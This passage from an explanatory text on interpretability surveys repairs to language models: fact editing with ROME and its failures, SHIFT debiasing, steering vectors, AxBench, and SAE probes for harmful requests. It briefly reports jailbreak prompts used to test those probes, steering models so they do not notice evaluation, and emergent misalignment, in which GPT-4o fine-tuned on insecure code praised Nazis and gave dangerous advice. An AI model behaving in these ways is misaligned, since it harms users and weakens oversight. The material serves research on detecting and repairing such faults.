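Only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which the researchers took to confirm the tracing results. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with a different location may still name the Space Needle as Seattle's landmark.

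### How little the location predicted

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit, it should also work for individual facts, so an edit at layer 6, for example, should succeed best on the facts that tracing places there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly.

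They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. For each layer, they calculated the tracing effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They measured the success of the edit as

(*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before),

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

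Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. In their regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But the conclusion held for rephrased sentences, similar subjects, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. High success at nearly every layer also casts doubt on the original assumption, since tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 changed the model's answers about them.

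Hase and colleagues next tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. They erased facts, strengthened facts the model already had, and trained the model to give the right answer even when noise obscured the subject. Tracing was most informative in that last task, which uses the same noise as tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer.

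### Three readings of the mismatch

One possibility is that causal tracing gives the wrong location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) found that the layer it picks can change with the wording of a sentence. In GPT-2 XL, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third version. An engineer couldn't choose one layer from these results. However, these are a few selected examples, and tracing looks more dependable on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared it with two other ways of locating facts in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found rank correlations across layers between 0.90 and 0.98.

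Hase and colleagues favour a second reading, in which tracing finds activations that carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will alter the output. In one diffusion model, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers where tracing found much less. Tracing can still be useful for other choices, such as which token to edit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and edits there work better on average than edits at other tokens.

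The third reading explains how an edit can succeed in the "wrong" layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer could override what five or ten others contribute, before or after it. Benz and colleagues give an example consistent with this. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", a sign of South Africa first appears among its top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. Hase and colleagues still find overriding surprising, because later layers normally depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

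The last two readings are compatible, and together they weaken a common way of checking explanations. Researchers often support a claim about location by editing that location and showing that the behaviour changes. If edits succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit is weak evidence for the claimed location. Backup heads cause the opposite problem, since they can make a change fail at a correctly identified location.

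### What stands near the Eiffel Tower in Rome?

Suppose the edit makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A consistent model should then also change some of its other answers and keep the rest. The table applies several published tests to this example.

| Question after the edit | Consistent answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What stands near the Eiffel Tower? | The Colosseum, not the Louvre | Combining the new fact with facts about Rome |
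| In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome | Reaching the new fact through another subject |
| Where is the Iron Lady, as the French call the tower? | Rome | Applying the fact to another name |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | The same as before | Keeping the subject's other properties |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Keeping facts about similar subjects |

ROME is designed to produce only one new answer. Its formula includes nothing to update related facts, such as which landmarks are near the tower once it is in Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such related answers changed correctly after thousands of edits. It counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged between 38% and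 66% accuracy.

Edited models usually applied the new fact when the subject was called by another name, scoring at least 86.8%. They did much worse on questions about the fact's logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, which have more related facts that need to change. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

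The baseline stated the new fact in the prompt, with a sentence such as "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome". On random facts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 82.5% on average, compared with 48.7% for ROME. The sentence has to be in every prompt, which is impractical for thousands of corrections, but the result shows that the model could infer many of the consequences of the new fact when the prompt included it.

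An edit can also spread too far. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) describes models that learned the new answer "Syria" and then also gave it when asked about a person's language. Similarly, a model might answer "Rome" when asked who built the Eiffel Tower. The paper found that an edit is more likely to reach a related fact when the two facts have similar gradients, meaning that training on either would push the weights in similar directions.

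In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) report the closest measured case to the Eiffel Tower example. They used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The usual test on similar subjects misses this because its sentences never mention the edited subject.

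Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore put the edited statement in front of each test sentence. In GPT-J edited with ROME, this lowered the share of similar subjects for which the true answer stayed more probable than the edited one from 79% to 33%. Part of the drop comes from the added statement, since the unedited model's share also fell, from 83% to 63%, but the gap between the two models grew from 4 points to 30. With fine-tuning that limited each weight's change, the share fell only to 54%, so this simpler method had milder side effects on this test, although it looked worse on CounterFact.

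### Damage from one edit and from a thousand

A single edit can ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. When the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, the denominator in the formula can be extremely small, and dividing by it makes the change to *W* enormous. In the China edit, both the denominator and the change to *W* were about a thousand times outside their normal range. Changing Germany's capital to Paris caused no such damage, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt.

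The original code caused part of the problem because it calculated the key inconsistently. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that models edited repeatedly with that code lost their ability to do other tasks almost immediately, and offers two corrected versions. Repeated edits cause problems even without this error. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a model gradually loses earlier edits and general skills. After enough edits, it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

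A rough calculation shows how small leaks can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits leaks 1% of its correction into the key of the same unrelated subject. If the corrections are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their combined effect is about √1000 × 1% = 32% of a full correction, compared with ten full corrections if they all point the same way. The edits also alter the activations that later layers receive, so the real damage may be greater.

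Researchers have tried to limit this interference. MEMIT, from the group that developed ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts each change to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge. But in real use, corrections arrive over time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 edits made one after another on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edited models then generated free-form answers to questions.

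With a corrected version of ROME, only 0.1% of the edits still worked at the end, and with MEMIT at most 0.2%. With ordinary fine-tuning of selected weights, 23% to 53% still worked, depending on the model, but it scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on preserving unrelated knowledge, so it was hardly a usable repair either. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added module, preserved unrelated answers perfectly, but at most 2.2% of its edits worked. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 edits in a single batch, though no method in the batch experiments reached 30%.

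### Editing the lookup of a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) target the lookup, the stage at which MLPs add information about the subject to the activations. They argue that earlier work looked for the wrong kind of location. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour the parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Changing these parts can suppress the answer in one format but leave the fact in the activations, so the model can still give it in another format. Guo and colleagues edit the lookup both to replace facts and to remove them from the model, which is called unlearning.

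Their main experiments concern which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup, they trained probes to detect the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many different answers for probes to work, so the researchers first used path patching to find the parts of the model that write the answer to the output, then looked for the MLPs that supply those parts with information.

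They fine-tuned only the chosen parts, training the model to give the new answers, keep its old answers about everyone else, and predict ordinary text well. For comparison, they also fine-tuned whole models, randomly chosen parts, and parts selected by causal tracing. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

After editing facts about individual athletes, the researchers asked the models about the same facts in multiple-choice form. Models edited at the lookup gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information when causal tracing had guided the edit, but only about 20% when the edit had targeted the lookup. Probes on the early layers could also still detect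 the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing.

The retraining test was informative for only one task. When the researchers changed the facts about every athlete in a sport at once, the old facts were easy to relearn whatever the location, and on CounterFact they were too hard to relearn with any method. In the whole-sport task, choosing the right parts of the model also made little difference to most scores. The best evidence therefore comes from editing facts about 16 or 64 athletes at a time, and researchers had already studied in detail how models look up this kind of fact.

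These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they used fine-tuning instead of a rank-one change, and they mainly measured whether the old fact could return, not whether the new answer appeared in the original sentence. An engineer can change that answer by editing any of many places in the model, but removing the old fact may require knowing how the model retrieves it.

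### Whether edits hold up in realistic use

Most editing methods owe their good reputation to easy tests. Yang and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Published success rates were around 96%, but in this test six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat. Individual results ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for fine-tuning.

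To find out where the lost success went, the researchers made the test realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b.

| Test conditions, each added to those above | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model builds on its own words, not on the correct ones | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
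| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The usual test of an edit gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The test also cuts the answer off at the right length. Without that cutoff, one edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

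An edit may also insert an association between two words instead of a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods descended from ROME by adding "not" to the prompt. For example, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the methods edited CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer 96% to 98% of the time for normal prompts and 67% to 77% for negated ones.

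ROME's formula suggests that the new answer can follow "not" because the correction enters at the last token of the name, before the model has processed "not", and later layers would have to cancel it. Models may also handle negation poorly without any edit, so we can't attribute the whole result to editing. The result was also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests, since on another dataset the new answer followed "not" only 4% to 8% of the time.

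In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked an edited Qwen2.5-7B model whether statements of the new facts were true or false. On CounterFact, the model called them true only 27% to 37% of the time, depending on the method, although it had completed most of the same statements with the new answer.

Orgad and colleagues counted model editing among the most concrete and best validated uses of interpretability. They also concede that such "surgical" repairs are "not yet fully practical", which fits these results better. Even so, the basic method has changed little. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes mainstream methods as still editing the second weight matrix of early MLPs and using the subject's last token as the key.

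*SCAN* (2026) uses attribution graphs to locate facts more finely than by layer, and reports near-perfect scores on standard editing tests after 1,000 successive edits. Without searching for new storage locations, *KLOD* (2026) changes the fine-tuning objective so that raising the probability of the new answer disturbs the probabilities of other words as little as possible. SCAN's result suggests that a more precise location can help with repeated edits. To show that its edits are ready for real use, researchers would also have to test them with free-form answers, negated questions and questions about other facts that should have changed as a result.

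## Repairing a model by changing its internal activity

An engineer can also repair a model without changing its weights, by switching features off or adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The repair lasts only while the intervention is in place, so the engineer can undo it at any time. The clearest success is a small experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which repaired a classifier that used people's gender to guess their profession.

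### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, averaged the activations of its next-to-last layer over the whole text, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

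They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It named the right profession only 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time.

Most ways of fixing such a fault need labelled examples that separate the two properties, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues assumed that the engineer had no such examples and did not know that gender was the problem. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps.

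1. Find the features that affect the classifier. SAEs at every layer supply the candidates. For a feature of strength *f*, the engineer estimates what would happen if it were zero:

   effect ≈ −*f* × (average gradient of *m* with respect to *f*).

Here *m* is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession, and the average covers ten steps between *f* and zero. Keeping only the features with large effects left a circuit of 67 features. A person then interprets each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and at the words whose probabilities change when it is off. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. The next step is to set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier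 runs. If necessary, the logistic regression is then retrained on the same biased biographies, with the features still off.

| Classifier | Right profession | Right gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Restricted to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
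| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the middle column. With retraining, SHIFT produced a classifier that performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. Retraining on biased biographies did not make the classifier rely on gender again, presumably because it no longer had access to most of the signs of gender.

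Human judgement worked better here than choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender, which required the balanced data and gave the same average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst group. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. People with machine learning experience rated features in this circuit 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and comparable neurons 36.0. However, Pythia-70M is tiny, and the later studies of interpretable neurons used much larger models.

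### Why this case was favourable

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the Bias in Bios dataset is too easy to validate the method. Words such as "she" and "Mrs" reveal a person's gender, so an engineer can just delete pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies. A classifier trained on the remaining text, using an early layer of the same language model, predicted the right profession 93.7% of the time and scored 89.2% on its worst group, matching SHIFT with retraining. With the layer from the original experiment, word deletion reached only 86.5%.

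The same analysis switched off only the ten features found just after the model converts words into numbers, before any layer has combined them. This raised accuracy to 85.6% overall and to 72.3% for the worst group. Switching off the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of the repair therefore came from hiding particular words from the classifier, which doesn't require understanding how the model represents gender.

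It also helped that one person could read all 67 features, the classifier had only two possible answers, and the balanced biographies showed at once whether the repair had worked. A fault such as flattery is harder to repair because no short list of words reveals it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* therefore proposes tests such as separating flattery from correctness in a reward model. It notes that researchers have since reported promising results for similar methods on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

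The disadvantage of word deletion is that the engineer must already know that gender is the cue. With SHIFT, people found the cue by reading the features. An engineer could stop after that step, delete the gendered words and retrain, much as the crowd workers did with the newsgroup classifier.

### Computing a steering vector

If the engineer already knows which behaviour to change, a steering vector is a simpler tool than an SAE. The usual recipe needs two sets of examples, with and without the behaviour:

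*w* = (average activations with the behaviour) − (average activations without it).

While the model runs, the engineer replaces the activations *h* at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*,

where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Researchers also steer models during training, and to keep them from noticing that they are being tested.

Take the invented online shop whose model accepts false claims about refunds, and suppose that one layer has only three activations.

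| Reply | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim | (4, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Checks the order record | (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 3) |

The steering vector is (3, 2, 1) − (1, 1, 3) = (2, 1, −2), and its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. To measure how far a reply lies along this direction, the engineer multiplies its activations by 2, 1 and −2, adds up the products and divides by 3. The average accepting reply scores 2 and the average checking reply scores −1.

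A new reply has the activations (3, 1, 2) and scores 1. Subtracting the whole vector gives (1, 0, 4), which scores −2, beyond the average checking reply. Subtracting two thirds of the vector would give a score of exactly −1. Subtracting three times the vector would give −8 and put the activations far from any in the examples. Later layers may not process such values sensibly, and the model may start to repeat itself or write nonsense.

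The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the accepting replies are also more informal, subtracting *w* will make the model more formal as well. An engineer can reduce this problem by collecting pairs of replies that differ mainly in the behaviour.

An SAE provides a direction for each feature without needing labelled examples. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues set one feature to a chosen strength, left the others unchanged, and added back the part of the activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If *f* is the feature's normal strength, *s* the chosen strength and *d* the feature's direction, the activity *h* becomes *h*′ = *h* + (*s* − *f*)*d*. This is almost the same operation as before, so which method works better depends on which finds the better direction.

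### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with each other and with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They tested two layers in each of the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, they produced 144 training examples with help from another language model, and half of the examples contained the concept.

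One task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. The test included deliberately misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The other task was to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*l*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

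3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*l*).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gains nothing by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" so often that the answer is useless. The table averages the results over the models and layers.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
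| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small change to activations) | | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning small added matrices) | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

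The researchers fine-tuned all weights only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, so the row for that method is less comparable with the others. Prompting steered best, and its lead was largest on the bigger model. Among the methods that steer along a single direction, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, worked best. It jointly trains that direction to detect the concept and to make good answers more likely.

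A linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering. Using the training examples to choose an SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A direction can indicate that a concept is present without making the model write about it. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between where a fact appears to be stored in a model and where editing it works best.

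The benchmark has two limitations as a test of repair. Its concepts come from automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and may be wrong, so some of the SAEs' poor results may be due to the labels. It also tests whether a method can add a topic to an answer, whereas most repairs have to remove a behaviour. Developers train models to follow instructions, so it is easy to get a model to talk about baseball by asking, but asking a model to stop flattering its users might not work.

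Another advantage of prompting is that anyone who can use a model can try it. As Orgad and colleagues point out, most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which the companies behind many of the strongest models don't give to outsiders.

### Probes for harmful requests

A repair need not be active all the time. If a detector can recognise a harmful request from the model's activations, the developer can refuse that request and leave other conversations alone. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs made better detectors, and found that SAE classifiers mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data.

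They expected an advantage because an ordinary probe uses all the activations at a layer and can pick up many accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer. The team trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts, using layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources.

Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The unfamiliar data contained jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

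The ordinary probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

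Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar data would have made the reconstructions seem good enough.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether better SAEs would solve this. The dictionary may lack some necessary features. But "harmful intent" may be too complicated a concept to build from a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. A probe may also rely on features for accidental cues instead of meaningful ones, because an SAE can have equally clear features for both.

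One test of harmful intent isn't enough to judge how useful SAEs are in general. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They also tested conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, with few examples, wrong labels, or one class much rarer than the other. Probes on SAE features did not consistently beat ordinary methods in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had reported a few months earlier.

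Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain these failures. An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do, and they usually contain less. A probe on features can outperform a probe on the activations only if the SAE makes the information easier to learn from, for example when there is too little data to train an ordinary probe well.

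### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Steering might work better if engineers chose features by their effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. The usual labels describe only the texts that activate a feature, so they can leave out its effect on the output, as with the "John" neuron.

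Strengthening two features of Gemma 2 had different effects. One feature, in layer 8, activated on the word "primary". Strengthening it had no visible effect at first, but strengthening it further made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, made words for hair more likely. With this feature at the right strength, the model continued "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

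The output score tells such features apart in three steps.

1. Translate the feature's direction into the 20 tokens it promotes most, using the logit lens.
2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up very high.
3. Take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute (1 − *r*/*V*) · *p*, where *r* is its rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is the increase over the same quantity without steering.

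The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005. High scores were rare in the first half of the model's layers and more common in the last third. The check needs one run per feature and no labelled examples, because the original value for a neutral opening is close to zero.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering task from AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
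|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new test without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes its gain over AxBench as two- to threefold, but the filter accounts for only some of it. In the paper's own tests, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain was present before filtering, so it must come from other differences between the two experiments.

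The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which features can steer. But an engineer who needs to change one particular behaviour can't swap it for an easier one, and if the feature for that behaviour has a low output score, the filter only indicates that steering is unlikely to work.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the labels instead. They matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches in each analysis. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. In several forums, steering then scored about as high as the figure AxBench reported for LoRA. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new, simpler labels.

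This result suggests that poor labels limited how well SAEs performed, although it is not directly comparable with AxBench because the concepts differ and the procedure keeps only the matches that look best. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, which one might not expect from the work on output features. Features that matched a human tag well usually pushed the model towards that tag's topic.

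Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where researchers can use it to confirm that a feature's label is right.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) addresses another weakness of the usual selection. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and ranking them by statistical score can miss some. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours may improve on the top-ranked features alone. Finding them requires a probe, though, and an engineer with the labelled examples to train one could also compute a difference of averages.

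### Discovering a cause and acting on a known one

Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record of SAEs by dividing the tasks into two groups. In AxBench and the probing experiments, the researcher names a concept at the start and the method has to detect or change it. In the other group, the researcher starts with a question, such as which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, and the method has to find the concepts that answer it. The answer may be something as familiar as surprise, but nobody could have specified it beforehand.

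SAEs suit the second group because they produce a long list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying what to look for. An engineer can build a probe for harmful intent only after thinking to look for it. An engineer who has no idea why a model fails doesn't know what to put in a prompt or a set of labelled examples.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. This happened because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison. The cleaning also helped the ordinary probe, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

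However, Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results with simpler methods, without SAEs, when they looked for false cues and poor data. One of their methods was to train an ordinary probe, run it on a large collection of general text and read the passages it scored highest. If those passages are full of question marks, the engineer learns that the probe responds to question marks, as an SAE would also have shown. Training an SAE is expensive, so this baseline is worth trying first, at least when the engineer has two sets of examples to compare.

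The distinction therefore helps explain where SAEs tend to do worse than other methods, but it is weaker evidence that they do better elsewhere. In AuditBench, where an agent had to discover hidden behaviours, SAEs helped with some behaviours but brought little overall benefit. Testing whether a method discovers more than its alternatives requires a separate comparison in which each method gets the same time and data.

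Engineers can therefore use different tools to find a problem and to fix it. An engineer might find an unexpected cause by reading SAE features, then correct it with a prompt, better data or fine-tuning. A correct diagnosis would not be a reason to use the SAE for the repair, and if SAE steering failed, that would not be evidence against the diagnosis.

### Checking the repair

With any tool, an engineer should use separate inputs to find a direction, choose its strength and measure the result. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half. Without this split, the reported score would partly reflect luck in the choice of strength.

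The engineer then needs to compare the result with those from a prompt and a random direction, as in the refund example. The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate the engineer can claim. If a fault doesn't appear in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 100 tests that is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million similar conversations.

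Side effects grow with the strength of the intervention. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method whose strength the researchers varied. In earlier layers, steering too strongly eventually made even the intended concept less present in the answers. These scores cover only a small part of what a model can do, since the answers had at most 128 tokens and the researchers did not test arithmetic, factual knowledge or the refusal of dangerous requests. A developer would have to run those tests before and after the change.

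Checks for side effects should focus on abilities closely related to the behaviour being removed. A model that no longer connects professions with race or gender might also have lost the ability to recognise what a name suggests about a person's background. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), Shan and Mueller switched off selected SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found that stereotypes about professions decreased while the model recognised names as accurately as before. This is better evidence of a precise repair than an unchanged score on general knowledge would be, because the repair was unlikely to damage general knowledge anyway.

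The results for SHIFT show how important it is for new inputs to include cases in which the fault would change the answer. The four groups in the balanced set were the same size, so the accuracy on each kind of biography can be calculated from the accuracies for profession and gender.

| Classifier | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% |
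| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% |

The repair made the classifier slightly worse on the kind of biography used in training, just as cleaning the newsgroup classifier had lowered its accuracy on the original messages.

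## Repairing a model through training

In the last step of SHIFT, the researchers retrained a small classifier with the gender features switched off. Engineers can also use explanations to guide the training of a language model, by identifying which examples to remove or which internal changes to prevent. This kind of repair changes the weights, so nobody has to intervene every time the model runs. It has to beat a strong baseline, which is retraining the model on better data without looking inside it.

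Researchers have tested most of these repairs on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data becomes harmful in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car repairs has a similar effect. Researchers train the model on the narrow fault but not on the general harmfulness, so the general harmfulness is a more natural fault than most of those in AuditBench.

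### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

1. Train an SAE on the activations of a middle layer. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
2. Run both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out harmful answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
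3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. Keep those that make it most harmful while no more than 10% of its answers become incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

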